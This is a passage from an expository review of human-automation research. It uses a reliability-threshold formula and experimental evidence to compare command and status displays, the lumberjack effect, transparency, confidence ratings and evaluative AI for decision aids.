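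Let *r* be the aid's reliability. When the aid is right, people choose correctly more often with the command display than with the status display, and *G* is the difference. When the aid is wrong, they choose correctly less often with the command display, and *L* is that difference. A wrong choice may do more harm in one situation than in the other, so let *k* be the harm from a wrong choice when the aid is wrong divided by the harm from a wrong choice when the aid is right.

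The average advantage of the command display is then:

*rG* − (1 − *r*)*kL*

This is positive when *r*(*G* + *kL*) is greater than *kL*, so the command display is better when:

*r* > *kL* / (*kL* + *G*)

Suppose *G* is 0.06 and *L* is 0.20. Over 1,000 decisions with an aid that is right 90% of the time, the command prevents 900 × 0.06 = 54 errors and causes 100 × 0.20 = 20. If all errors are equally serious (*k* = 1), the company should choose the command. The threshold for the aid's accuracy is 0.20/0.26, or about 77%.

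If each error made when the aid is wrong does five times the usual damage, the 20 extra errors count as 100 ordinary ones, and the company should choose the status display. The threshold rises to 1.00/1.06, or about 94%.

A high *k* is plausible because aids often fail in unusual situations, which may also be the dangerous ones. A program that recommends good turns in open water might recommend bad ones in a crowded strait, where a bad turn is more likely to end in a collision.

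A designer who can't put a number on *k* may still be able to say whether it is above or below some figure. With the same *G* and *L*, the two displays are equally good when *k* = *rG*/((1 − *r*)*L*):

| Reliability | Value of *k* above which the status display is better |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2 |
| 90% | 2.7 |
| 95% | 5.7 |
| 99% | 30 |
| 99.9% | 300 |

These values of *G* and *L* are only illustrative. Estimating them would require each display's accuracy when the advice is right and when it is wrong, which the experiments described so far rarely report separately.

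The formula also works for comparing an aid with no aid, and figures are available for that comparison. In the icing experiment, an accurate aid lowered the stall rate by 12 percentage points and an inaccurate one raised it by 59, so the threshold at *k* = 1 is 0.59/0.71, or 83%, but the aid was right only 70% of the time. For the physicians who used CORA, the gain was 17 points and the loss 18, so the threshold is 51%, and CORA was right in about 88% of their decisions.

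According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect*, people may keep depending on a diagnostic aid when its reliability drops below about 75%, even if they would do better to ignore it. The 75% figure compares having an aid with having none, so its closeness to the 77% above is a coincidence.

### What distrust does to the threshold

Suppose the officers have seen the aid fail and now ignore half of its recommendations at random. They lose half the benefit of its correct advice and avoid half the harm of its wrong advice. Halving both *G* and *L* leaves the threshold at 77% but halves the command display's net benefit or net harm. In the example with 90% reliability and *k* = 1, the net benefit falls from 34 errors prevented to 17.

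Distrust does more damage if it affects only the correct advice. An officer who has lost confidence in the aid might reject only its surprising advice, such as a left turn against the usual rule. If most of the aid's errors are ordinary-looking right turns, she will lose the benefit of its correct left turns and still follow its mistakes. Halving only *G* raises the threshold to 0.20/0.23, or 87%, and reduces the net benefit in the example to seven errors.

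The best outcome is that officers learn which advice to doubt. If this halves *L* and leaves *G* alone, the threshold falls to 63%.

People can waste much of the possible gain even when an aid is very good. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people judged whether a signal was present, with an aid that gave a yes-or-no answer and a level of certainty. The aid's sensitivity score (*d′*) was 3, which corresponds to about 93% correct answers if signals appear half the time and the aid isn't biased towards either answer. People combined the aid's answers with their own judgments much less efficiently than pairs of people combined their judgments, apparently because they used the aid too little. A designer who estimates *G* from the aid's accuracy alone will therefore set the threshold too low.

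*L* may also grow as an aid gets more reliable, because users have less reason to check it. Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time and *k* = 5. Over 1,000 decisions, the command prevents 57 errors and causes 10, which count as 50, so it is slightly better than the status display. If users have stopped checking and *L* is 0.40 instead of 0.20, the command causes 20 errors, which count as 100, and the status display is clearly better. A company that makes its aid more reliable may therefore also need a higher threshold.

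### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only correct and incorrect decisions. A command may also save time, which the officer can spend on something else, and it may wear away her skill at choosing turns herself. Let *T* be the value of the time saved per decision and *S* the cost of the lost skill, both measured in ordinary errors. The threshold becomes:

(*kL* − *T* + *S*) / (*kL* + *G*)

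If the time saved on 100 decisions is worth as much as preventing one error, *T* is 0.01 and the threshold at *k* = 1 falls from 77% to 73%. If the harm from lost skill is twice the value of that time, the threshold rises to 81%. Time saved is fairly easy to measure in a simulator, but skill may fade over years, and a company might not notice until the aid breaks down and nobody can do the job without it.

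*An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* summarises guidance by Parasuraman and colleagues on how much a machine should do. The designer first considers workload, complacency, users' awareness of the situation and loss of skill, and adjusts the machine's role accordingly. Only then does she consider reliability and the consequences of wrong decisions. This order keeps her from forgetting the harms that are hardest to measure, but it doesn't determine how much lost skill to accept for a given gain in accuracy.

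The formula also assumes that both displays are wrong in the same cases. A command can be right even when the estimate behind it is slightly off, so the formula underestimates the benefit of command displays. Suppose people with a status display choose correctly 85% of the time when it is right and 60% when it is wrong, and people with a command display do so 91% and 40% of the time. *G* and *L* are still 0.06 and 0.20. If the status display is right 70% of the time and the command display 75%, the status group gets 77.5% of its decisions right and the command group 78.3%. The command group does better even though its display's reliability is below the 77% threshold.

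*G* and *L* also vary from one decision to another. In the first experiment in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people gained more from an aid when the task was difficult. The difference was less apparent in the second experiment, which mixed reliable, unreliable and unaided trials at random. If *G* is 0.02 for easy decisions and 0.10 for hard ones, and *L* is 0.20 for both, the thresholds are 91% and 67%. But aids tend to be less reliable on hard problems, so it isn't obvious which decisions would benefit more from a command.

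Small errors in *G* can change the answer too. If an experiment puts *G* at 6 percentage points with a margin of error of 5 points either way, the threshold at *k* = 1 could be anywhere from 65% to 95%, even if *L* is known exactly. It is also hard to measure reliability precisely enough when the threshold is high. An aid that was right in 96 of 100 test cases could easily have a true reliability of 91% or 98%, so the test would not show whether the aid passes a threshold of 94%.

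### Evidence from 18 experiments

The formula is useful only if commands bring both a gain and a loss. The main evidence from pooled experiments is the 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation.

Few of the original papers gave effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues used ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the aids by degree of automation and again by how well people did with them. They treated two aids as tied unless the difference was statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if people always did better with more automation and −1 if they always did worse, and averaged the correlations across experiments.

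| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance, with the aid working | 16 | 0.509 | 0.0005 |
| Manual performance after the aid breaks down | 9 | −0.337 | 0.031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 0.049 |
| Self-reported workload | 12 | −0.242 | 0.056 |

With more automation, people performed better and reported somewhat less work while the aid was working. But they had less situation awareness, meaning they knew less about what was going on in the system they were supervising, and they coped worse when the aid failed. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

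The gain is better established than the losses. Onnasch and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which are reasonable if one is sure of the direction in advance. Two-tailed tests would double the p values for manual performance and situation awareness to about 0.06 and 0.10. The correlations also can't be used to estimate *G* or *L*, because a one-point improvement and a thirty-point improvement get the same rank if both are significant.

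Onnasch and colleagues then looked at the six experiments that compared aids across the boundary between analysing information and selecting an action, which is also the boundary between status and command displays. The correlation with routine performance rose to 0.68, and that with manual performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. They concluded that people are much more vulnerable to failures once an aid takes over some or all of the choice of action, because choosing for themselves keeps them aware of the situation.

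The failure in this measure is a complete breakdown, after which people have to do the task by hand, so the result is weaker support than it seems for the claim that wrong commands do more harm than wrong status reports. An officer whose screen goes blank knows she must work out the turn herself, but she may not realise anything has failed if the screen wrongly reads "turn right". Wickens, Clegg and colleagues also treat incorrect advice separately from missing advice in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*.

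The figure of −0.90 also comes from only two of the six experiments, the ones that measured manual performance after a breakdown. Their correlations were −0.816 and −1. The other four include the icing, aircraft-identification and targeting experiments, so the figure doesn't reflect their findings about wrong advice.

Both experiments used the simulated space capsule. In Manzey and colleagues' experiment, only students with the most automated aid, which repaired faults as well as diagnosing them, had trouble when they had to return to manual work. The ranking method gives a correlation of exactly −0.816 when one of three aids is worse and the other two tie. Adding a list of recommended actions to the diagnosis therefore made no detectable difference. The night-time experiment compared an aid that diagnosed faults with one that also repaired them, and had no aid that only recommended actions.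 With just two aids to rank, any significant difference, however small, gives a correlation of −1.

The harm in these two experiments came from letting the machine act, and neither shows that a recommendation causes the same harm. Wrong advice enters the meta-analysis in one place, where Onnasch and colleagues counted following it as a sign of poor situation awareness. But they combined this with questionnaires, missed events and other measures, so the −0.294 doesn't isolate its effect. The meta-analysis supports the case against commands only indirectly, and the experiments on wrong advice are better evidence.

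### Newer experiments with air traffic

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, partly replicated the trade-off with 204 students, who watched a simulated airspace for aircraft that would pass too close to each other. Half of the students had an aid that highlighted pairs at the same height on converging paths, including pairs that would pass at a safe distance. The other half had an aid that resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. Both aids missed the same six of the 30 conflicts.

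Students with the automatic aid took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed, but they resolved about as many. Students with the highlighting aid more often intervened when there was no conflict. Here too, the more automated aid acted instead of advising, so the delay may have come from having nothing to do rather than from being given a recommendation.

A related experiment with 192 people suggests that the less automated aid is not always safer. The automation failed only once for each person, as it might in a real control room. People were 42 percentage points more likely to miss the failure if their aid highlighted aircraft than if it resolved conflicts automatically. They had probably learned to look only at highlighted aircraft, so they missed a pair that wasn't highlighted. A status display that directs people's attention can lead to serious omission errors, and a designer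 should include these in any estimate of *L*.

When people had both aids and only the automatic one failed, they noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than people who had the automatic aid alone. When both aids failed together, people missed the failure more often than with the automatic aid alone. This matches the earlier point that a status line protects against a wrong command only if the status line is correct.

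### The dispute over realistic work

Most of the 18 experiments tested students on tasks they had learned in a few hours. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four tested anyone else. In those four, the correlations between degree of automation and routine performance were −0.816, 0, 0 and 1, which average about 0.05. These results make even the benefit of automation doubtful for professionals, although four experiments are too few to rule it out.

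Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, also reported an experiment of their own, which they had not originally planned as a test of the lumberjack effect. Licensed crews carried out procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant's control room, either by hand or with one of three levels of help from a computerised procedure system. The crews' situation awareness improved with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. They found no effect on workload or on performance when something failed.

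Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation) that the study had simulated the wrong failure. A valve in the plant would not close, but the procedure system kept working. They argue that more help from a working system might well improve the crew's response to a stuck valve. Such a test gives evidence about *G* but not about *L*.

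This objection is convincing about wrong advice. A proper test would have had the system recommend a wrong step in the procedure, or at least stop working.

Wickens and colleagues also criticise the measure of situation awareness, in which operators said how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. They add that each condition had only eight crews, perhaps too few to detect a difference, and that the experiment did not measure routine performance to compare with performance in a failure.

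The crews' opinions fit the lumberjack effect better than their performance did, because they reported more trouble staying involved as the automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance hadn't suffered, while Wickens and colleagues think they deserved more. Both results could be accurate if experienced crews notice they are becoming less involved and work harder to compensate. The experiment can't show whether that effort would be enough in a harder emergency.

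Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their conclusion that designers have little evidence for the lumberjack effect in complex work. Wickens and colleagues had called the matter open, which is fair because an experiment that doesn't test the failure of an aid can't refute the effect, and the experiments with students can't establish it for a control room.

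The icing experiment is one of the four whose participants weren't students, and it included wrong advice, although Jamieson and Skraaning's table, like the meta-analysis, gives only its result for routine performance. In a realistic simulator, wrong commands harmed the professional pilots' performance more than wrong status reports did. There is therefore reason to be cautious about commands whoever is right about the nuclear crews, though one experiment with 27 pilots is limited evidence for advising designers in other industries.

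Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that it helps designers to rank systems by degree of automation. They cite a 2013 report to the US Federal Aviation Administration, which found that several airlines had started with rigid levels of automation for their crews and later dropped them. Pilots use the autopilot, the flight director and the automatic throttle in many combinations, which don't form a single scale. This is a good objection to giving a whole cockpit one rank, but a designer can still ask whether each function should report or recommend.

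Research on the nuclear case continues, partly for commercial reasons. *A Level-of-Automation Testbed for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) describes an economic need to consider more automation as advanced reactors approach deployment.

### When neither display is best

A command display can pass the threshold and still be a poor use of the aid. Suppose officers choose correctly 86% of the time with a status display and 89% with a command display, but the program alone would be right 90% of the time. Letting the program make the turn would then work better than either display. If the program were right only 80% of the time and the officers were right 90% of the time without it, they might do better without either display.

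According to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), which re-analyses the 74 studies in a recent meta-analysis, people working with AI did not on average outperform whichever of the two was better alone. The studies don't sort AI systems into command and status displays, so the result doesn't favour either. A company may also have reasons other than average accuracy, such as the law, to keep an officer in charge.

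According to the re-analysis, the average is too pessimistic because the experiments paid too little attention to how people learn. An officer who finds out after each turn whether the advice was right may learn when to reject it, which lowers *L*, and when to accept it, which raises *G*. If *L* fell from 0.20 to 0.10 and *G* rose from 0.06 to 0.08, the threshold at *k* = 1 would drop from 77% to 56%. She may not get such feedback at sea, and without it neither number will improve with experience.

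## Adding reasons and confidence ratings to a recommendation

A company that prefers a command display can keep "turn right 30 degrees" on the screen and add information that helps the officer catch mistakes. Reasons show how the aid reached its recommendation, and researchers usually call a display that includes reasons "transparent". A confidence rating estimates the chance that this particular recommendation is right.

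Reasons and confidence ratings affect different parts of the formula for the value of a check, *e* × *d* × *L* − *C*. Good reasons make a check easier (a lower *C*) and more likely to reveal an error (a higher *d*). In the earlier example, a check was worth making if the aid was wrong more than 12.5% of the time. If reasons on the screen cut *C* from 10 to 3, that threshold falls to 3.75%. A confidence rating replaces the aid's average error rate, *e*, with an estimate for the case in front of the officer, so she can check only the doubtful ones.

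### Finding the faulty step

Caskade, the ship-steering aid, adds up penalties for distance, heading and regulations. Suppose a fault makes it ignore a regulation, and it recommends a left turn. An officer who sees only "turn left" gets no sign of the fault. If the screen also shows "distance 0.1, heading 0.1, regulations 0", an officer who knows that a left turn breaks the rules can see that the last figure is wrong. If the screen showed the multiplication too, she could also spot a fault that counted distance twice.

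A bad position reading is harder to find. A distance penalty of 1.0 looks the same whether the position behind it is right or wrong, so the user would have to check the position against the radar. Anyone who knows the rules can spot a faulty rule or weighing from the reasons, but spotting a faulty estimate takes other evidence.

Reasons can also reveal errors that don't affect the recommendation. A slightly wrong distance may not change which turn is best, so an officer who rejects a recommendation whenever she finds an error in the reasoning will reject some correct ones.

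### Reasons in the vehicle task

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested both additions on 131 students at the University of Western Australia. The task was much like the one in Gegoff and colleagues' 2025 experiment, but every mission came with a recommendation, which was right 75% of the time. Students had 25 seconds to accept the recommended vehicle or choose the other one. After each mission, they learned whether they and the aid had been right.

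Each student did 100 missions with a plain display, which showed only the aid's weights for travel time, fuel and visibility. They did another 100 with a fuller display, which showed the aid's score for each vehicle and how that score had been adjusted for conditions such as rain. If the aid had failed to account for rain, the rain symbol was missing from its chart but still visible on the map. In a tenth of the missions with correct advice, the charts contained an error that didn't affect the choice, so students couldn't rely on rejecting the advice whenever they found a mistake.

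About half of the students also saw confidence ratings.

| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plain display, no ratings | 85% | 72% |
| Reasons, no ratings | 91% | 73% |
| Plain display with ratings | 87% | 72% |
| Reasons and ratings | 91% | 73% |

Based on these figures, giving reasons raised the share of correct choices by three to five percentage points. Students given reasons also took about a second less to make correct choices and reported slightly less workload.

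The whole gain came from students accepting more correct advice. They rejected almost exactly as much wrong advice as before, although the fuller display contained the clue they needed. They may have used the charts to confirm the recommendation rather than to look for faults in it.

Tatasciore and colleagues describe this as a stronger bias towards agreeing with the aid and warn that reasons could lead to overreliance. The description is technically correct, because the students agreed more often overall. But they accepted more correct advice and no more wrong advice, so the extra agreement only helped them in this experiment.

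### Reasons with a better or worse aid

People have less reason to study an explanation if the aid is nearly always right. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, compared an aid that was right 65% of the time with one that was right 90% of the time. Each of the 193 participants used one of these aids with one of two displays. Both displays showed the aid's final scores, and the fuller one also showed how the aid had calculated them.

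Participants had to choose a vehicle and judge whether the aid's information was accurate. The researchers counted correct advice as used well only if the participant both accepted it and judged the information's accuracy correctly. The approximate figures in the table are estimates from the published averages and test results.

| | Correct advice well used, 65% aid | Correct advice well used, 90% aid | Wrong advice rejected, 65% aid | Wrong advice rejected, 90% aid |
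|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final scores only | about 83% | about 93% | about 67% | 67% |
| Final scores and calculations | about 93% | about 94% | 76% | 65% |

People made much poorer use of correct advice from the less reliable aid when they were not shown the calculations. Showing the calculations almost eliminated this disadvantage. A user who knows that an aid is often wrong can reject its advice on general suspicion, or look at the calculation and see that the advice is right this time.

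Some of the improvement may have come from the second judgment. To count as using the advice well, a participant had to accept the right vehicle and also notice any harmless error in the scores. Such errors are easier to notice when the calculation is on the screen. The experiment therefore shows that people made better-informed use of correct advice, but not exactly how many fewer correct recommendations they rejected.

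The calculations did not help people reject wrong advice from the 90% aid. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people with the better aid looked at the calculations less closely. This fits the formula, since a low *e* makes even an easy check less worthwhile. But the evidence is weak. The drop from 76% to 65% is only narrowly significant in a planned test, and the overall interaction between reliability and display is not significant (p = .12). The researchers also didn't record where people looked.

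### When reasons make people agree too much

More transparent advice was harmful in a 2021 vehicle experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, as summarised by Tatasciore and colleagues. People given it rejected less of the wrong advice and were worse at telling right advice from wrong. The result was milder in two other experiments by Tatasciore's group, where people told right from wrong better, but mainly by accepting more correct advice.

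The most likely difference is whether people compare the reasons with independent evidence. In the 2024 experiment, the map showed every condition that the aid should have taken into account, students had little else to do, and they learned the right answer each time. Someone who reads the charts without looking at the map will find a coherent case for the recommendation even when the aid has left something out. People also have less reason to look at the map when the aid is reliable, because they expect few errors. The form of the reasons may also matter. Gegoff and colleagues think people decided faster in their experiment because it used charts and symbols, whereas many earlier experiments used text.

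No single experiment has varied all these conditions, so they are only possible explanations for the disagreement. Tatasciore and colleagues report that studies with experts in more realistic settings, including nuclear control rooms and ship navigation, have generally favoured transparency. But in many of those studies the experts were supervising a machine that acted on its own, so they had no separate recommendation to accept or reject. Tatasciore and colleagues advise care when the decision is urgent, as it often is in navigation, because an officer with forty seconds may not have time to read the reasons.

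### Reasons from AI systems

A vehicle chart shows the calculation that produced the advice, so a mistake in the advice has to appear somewhere in the chart. A language model that cites sources instead gives the doctor something to read in support of its advice. The source may be real and accurate but have little to do with the patient, and the doctor needs to read it carefully to find that out.

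In Chanda and colleagues' experiment with CORA, physicians seldom gave up a right answer unless they thought a cited source supported CORA's wrong one. They seemed to respond to the quality of the evidence, as a designer would want, but they often found support for a wrong answer.

The experiment didn't compare CORA with and without citations, so it can't show whether the citations did more harm than good. Physicians might have followed even more of its wrong answers without citations to check. A fair test would show the same answers to two groups, one with citations and one without, and count the right and wrong answers each group accepted.

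*A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* predicts that explanations that include an AI system's confidence will help pilots rely on it appropriately. The paper is a proposal and does not test this prediction. It recommends that experiments measure when pilots intervene and how well they recover after an error, as well as whether their trust matches the system's ability.

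### Confidence ratings in simulated icing

In an earlier experiment with pilots, one benefit of confidence ratings was better recovery. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 simulated approaches with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice. Fifteen pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other 15 saw a continually updated graph of its confidence.

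Pilots with the updated ratings had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and were more likely to reverse their first response if it wasn't working. Reversing matters because the responses to wing ice and tail ice are nearly opposite. A pilot who has lowered the nose on bad advice can still recover if she realises in time that she should raise it. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, the pilots with ratings were also less likely to follow wrong advice.

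The ratings were unusually informative. The aid was right on 89% of trials when its confidence was high and on only 25% when its confidence was low. If there are only two possible responses, a pilot who always does the opposite of the low-confidence advice will be right 75% of the time. Some pilots reported a similar strategy of always disagreeing with that advice, which would have worked well on average but made them reject it when it was correct.

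Because there were only two possible responses, a designer who knew these figures could program the aid to recommend the other one whenever its confidence was low. That would work better than showing a rating. The experiment therefore shows that pilots can use a strong warning, but real aids will rarely be able to give one this strong.

The published summary of the results doesn't separate status displays from command displays, so we can't tell from it whether confidence ratings help most with commands. One might expect them to, because Sarter and Schroeder had found that wrong commands did the most damage.

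### Why ratings made no difference to students

In Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment, the ratings were less extreme. Students learned that "highly confident" meant 90% and "somewhat confident" meant 60%, and both figures were accurate:

| Rating | Correct recommendations per 100 missions | Wrong recommendations per 100 missions | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
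| Highly confident | 45 | 5 | 91% | 64% |
| Somewhat confident | 30 | 20 | 87% | 74% |

The students used the ratings. When the aid was only somewhat confident, they rejected more of its wrong advice but also accepted less of its correct advice. They also took longer, about 12.0 seconds for a correct choice instead of 10.3. Overall, students with ratings chose correctly on about 85% of missions and students without them on about 84%, which was not a significant difference.

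Even perfect use of the ratings would have helped very little, so this result need not mean that students used them poorly. The average student could tell right advice from wrong with a *d′* of about 2. According to signal detection theory, which describes how to combine uncertain evidence with a known error rate, someone with that ability could get at most 87.3% of missions right without ratings and 88.8% with them. A gain of 1.5 percentage points would be hard to detect with about 65 students in each group.

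The gain is so small because 60% is still better than a coin toss and the students could judge the vehicles quite well themselves. Following the advice on every mission would have given 75% correct choices, compared with 65% for following it only when the aid was highly confident and otherwise doing the opposite. In McGuirl and Sarter's experiment, the equivalent policy would have worked very well.

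Reasons did not make the ratings more useful. The ratings shifted students' choices in much the same way with either display. Tatasciore and colleagues had expected a low rating to prompt students to study the charts, which should have helped them reject wrong advice while still accepting correct advice.

The researchers also assigned the ratings at random within the correct and incorrect recommendations, so a low rating didn't mean that the mission was especially hard. A real aid will probably have low confidence in cases that are hard for people too. In Pharmer and colleagues' experiment, the ratings did follow the difficulty of the problem, but they didn't help either. A warning to check is less useful if the user can't tell which answer is right. In the formula, suppose the aid is wrong 30% of the time on hard cases but a check reveals only 30% of the errors. Checking then prevents an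 average loss of 0.3 × 0.3 × 100 = 9, which is still less than the 10 lost by checking.

Confidence ratings have often failed to help in other tasks too. In experiments cited by Tatasciore and colleagues, Bartlett and McCarley had people judge whether an image contained more blue or orange dots. Showing the aid's certainty as a score, as odds such as 39:1 or as a percentage did not improve their choices. In *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems* (2012), Price had people choose prescription drug plans with an aid that showed its confidence in forms including numbers, pie charts, colours and faces. None of them changed trust or performance compared with showing no rating, and Price doubts whether people used the ratings at all.

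Price argues that comparing many drug plans already takes all of a person's attention, so another number doesn't help. Yet graded alarms, which distinguish "potentially too high" from "too high", have helped people who were busy with a second task. Both make sense if a rating helps when it saves work. A busy operator can skip investigating a weak alarm, but someone choosing a drug plan still has to compare the plans, so the rating is one more thing to consider.

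An aid can also withhold advice when its confidence is low. This helped the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, who lost little correct advice because nearly all the withheld predictions were wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues' aid was right in 60% of its low-confidence cases, so withholding advice in those cases would have deprived the students of much more correct advice.

### What a rating of 90% has to mean

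A confidence rating is calibrated if the aid is right as often as the rating implies. For example, about nine in ten recommendations marked "90%" should be correct. If a rating is poorly calibrated, it will prompt users to check the wrong cases.

Suppose an aid makes 1,000 recommendations and gets 100 wrong, 40 in 800 easy cases (5%) and 60 in 200 hard cases (30%). As before, a check costs 10 and catches 80% of errors, and an uncaught error costs 100, so the officer checks whenever the rating implies an error rate above 12.5%.

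| Rating on easy cases | Rating on hard cases | Checks | Cost of checks | Losses avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 70% | 200 | 2,000 | 4,800 | 2,800 |
| 95% | 95% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 70% | 1,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 | −2,000 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the calibrated ratings in the second row help. In the third row, ratings that are too high for the hard cases leave the officer where she would be without any. In practice she might be worse off, because a 95% rating could lead her to skip a check she would have made on her own suspicion. In the fourth row, ratings that are too low for the easy cases make her check everything, which is a net loss.

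The last row shows that a useful confidence rating has to be calibrated and also has to differ between the cases where the aid is usually right and the cases where it is often wrong. An aid that is right 90% of the time overall and always displays "90%" is perfectly calibrated, but the officer can't use the rating to decide which cases to check.

Measuring calibration takes as much data as measuring reliability, and the result can go out of date when conditions change. A confidence rating that was accurate in open water may be far too high in a crowded strait.

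The most dangerous errors may come with high ratings, because an aid can't allow for information it doesn't have. If a faulty sensor gives a clear but wrong position, the aid may show "95%" beside a turn that leads to a collision. In a study by Tatasciore and colleagues, students rejected only 64% of wrong advice that came with a high rating, compared with 73% among students who saw no ratings. Such errors were rare, as expected with calibrated ratings, but would have been much more common if the ratings had been too high.

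Users can also misuse a calibrated rating. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss, 2009), 41 students saw radar-style images for one second each, then an aid's estimate of the chance that the image contained a target. The estimates were 75%, 50% or 25%, and targets appeared at those rates. With clear images, students reported a target on 77% of trials when the estimate was 75%, 52% when it was 50%, and 34% when it was 25%.

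Spain and Bliss took this close match as a sign that ratings can help people trust an aid appropriately. But matching the rating is a poor way to use it. A student who always reported a target when the rating was 75%, and never did when it was 25%, would have been right 75% of the time at each rating. The published averages imply that students were right on only about 70% of trials at each. They could see little in one second, so they should have based most of their answers on the rating.

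People also tend to be less well calibrated than the aids they use. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)* reports a test of a tool that gives pilots the probability of dangerous weather along a route. The researchers scored people's judgments by squaring the difference between the stated probability and what happened. A forecast of 80% gets a penalty of 0.04 if the storm arrives and 0.64 if it doesn't. The most accurate version of the tool improved people's scores by 41% compared with no tool, while a version closer in accuracy to current forecasts improved them by 7%. Even with the most accurate version, people's judgments were much less well calibrated than the tool's. The researchers suggest that people might rely on the tool more if they knew how accurate it was, or if it presented the probabilities differently.

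## Giving evidence or options without a recommendation

An officer who sees "turn right 30 degrees" on the screen can follow it without reading the reasons or confidence rating shown with it. A designer can instead leave the recommendation out, or delay it until the officer has thought about the problem. The table shows four ways to do this, with invented wording.

| Design | What the officer sees | The mistake it targets |
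|---|---|---|
| Evidence alone | "Closest approach 150 metres, in six minutes. Other ship on your right." | Acting without working out the situation |
| Evidence for and against each option | "Right turn: follows the rules, passes at 300 metres. Left turn: breaks the rules, passes at 500 metres." | Looking only for evidence that favours one answer |
| Comment on her own plan | She enters "right 20 degrees", and the screen shows "passes at 200 metres, two minutes' delay" | Missing the flaws in a plan, or never forming one |
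| Advice after a first decision | She chooses a turn, then sees "turn right 30 degrees" | Letting the advice shape how she reads the evidence |

A display that delays its advice is still a command display. The other three designs give no instruction, but an officer can sometimes infer one from the evidence. If everything on the screen favours a right turn, she may turn right with no more thought than if the screen had displayed that instruction.

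### Evaluative AI

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes a design called evaluative AI, which gives evidence on each option and comments on the user's own ideas. Miller argues that a program that recommends an answer and then explains it gets the user thinking about the wrong question. A doctor who sees "melanoma" and a list of reasons starts judging the program's reasoning instead of the patient's skin. She may also fix on melanoma and stop considering other diagnoses.

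Miller's example is a program for diagnosing skin lesions. It starts with seven possible diagnoses and highlights the three that are likely. The doctor picks one of them, basal cell carcinoma, and sees the evidence for and against it. The lesion's colour, its position on the back, the scarring and the occasional bleeding support the diagnosis. Its asymmetric shape, the itching and a recent change of colour count against it. She can then do the same for melanoma. The program never recommends a diagnosis. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind for images of skin cancer.

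The highlighting can still mislead her. If the true diagnosis is one of the four the program left out, she may never look at it.

Miller stresses the importance of evidence against an option. He cites Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixed on their first diagnosis did badly, and those who kept an open mind about every possibility did little better. The best results came from trainees who jumped to a diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it. This suggests that an early answer does little harm if people go on to test it. Most explanations don't help people do this, because they list only what supports the recommendation.

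Miller acknowledges that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that evaluative AI will probably take more effort and be less popular than a plain recommendation. He recommends it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where the user has time to explore, so his recommendation doesn't cover an officer with forty seconds to avoid a collision.

### A test with house prices

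Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on 302 people, who judged whether houses had a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age, location and quality of construction. A computer model also calculated how strongly each fact counted for or against a price, using a measure called the weight of evidence. For a high price, this is:

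log (share of high-priced houses with the feature / share of other houses with the feature)

Suppose 60% of high-priced houses are well built, compared with 20% of the others. Good construction then has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of a high price. If 10% of high-priced houses are old, compared with 40% of the others, old age has a weight of log ¼, or about −1.4. For a well-built old house, the total is −0.3, so the evidence leans slightly against a high price. (Adding the weights assumes that the features are independent.)

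Le and colleagues divided the participants into three groups:

- 102 saw the model's answer, with the evidence for and against it.
- 99 saw the same evidence, but not the answer it referred to.
- 101 saw the evidence for and against all three prices, without the model's answer.

The last group had evaluative AI. The model was right about six of the twelve houses.

| | Answer with its evidence | Evidence for a hidden answer | Evidence on all three prices |
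|---|---|---|---|
| Model right: chose the correct price | 82% | 59% | 76% |
| Model wrong: chose the model's price | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Average time for the whole task | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

Hiding the model's answer seems to account for the whole drop in overreliance, since the share of people who chose the model's wrong price fell to about the same level in both groups that didn't see the answer. But when the model was right, hiding its answer lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points. Adding evidence on the other two prices recovered most of that loss, presumably because people no longer had to guess which price the evidence was about. The differences in time were not significant, so the extra effort Miller expected did not measurably slow people down.

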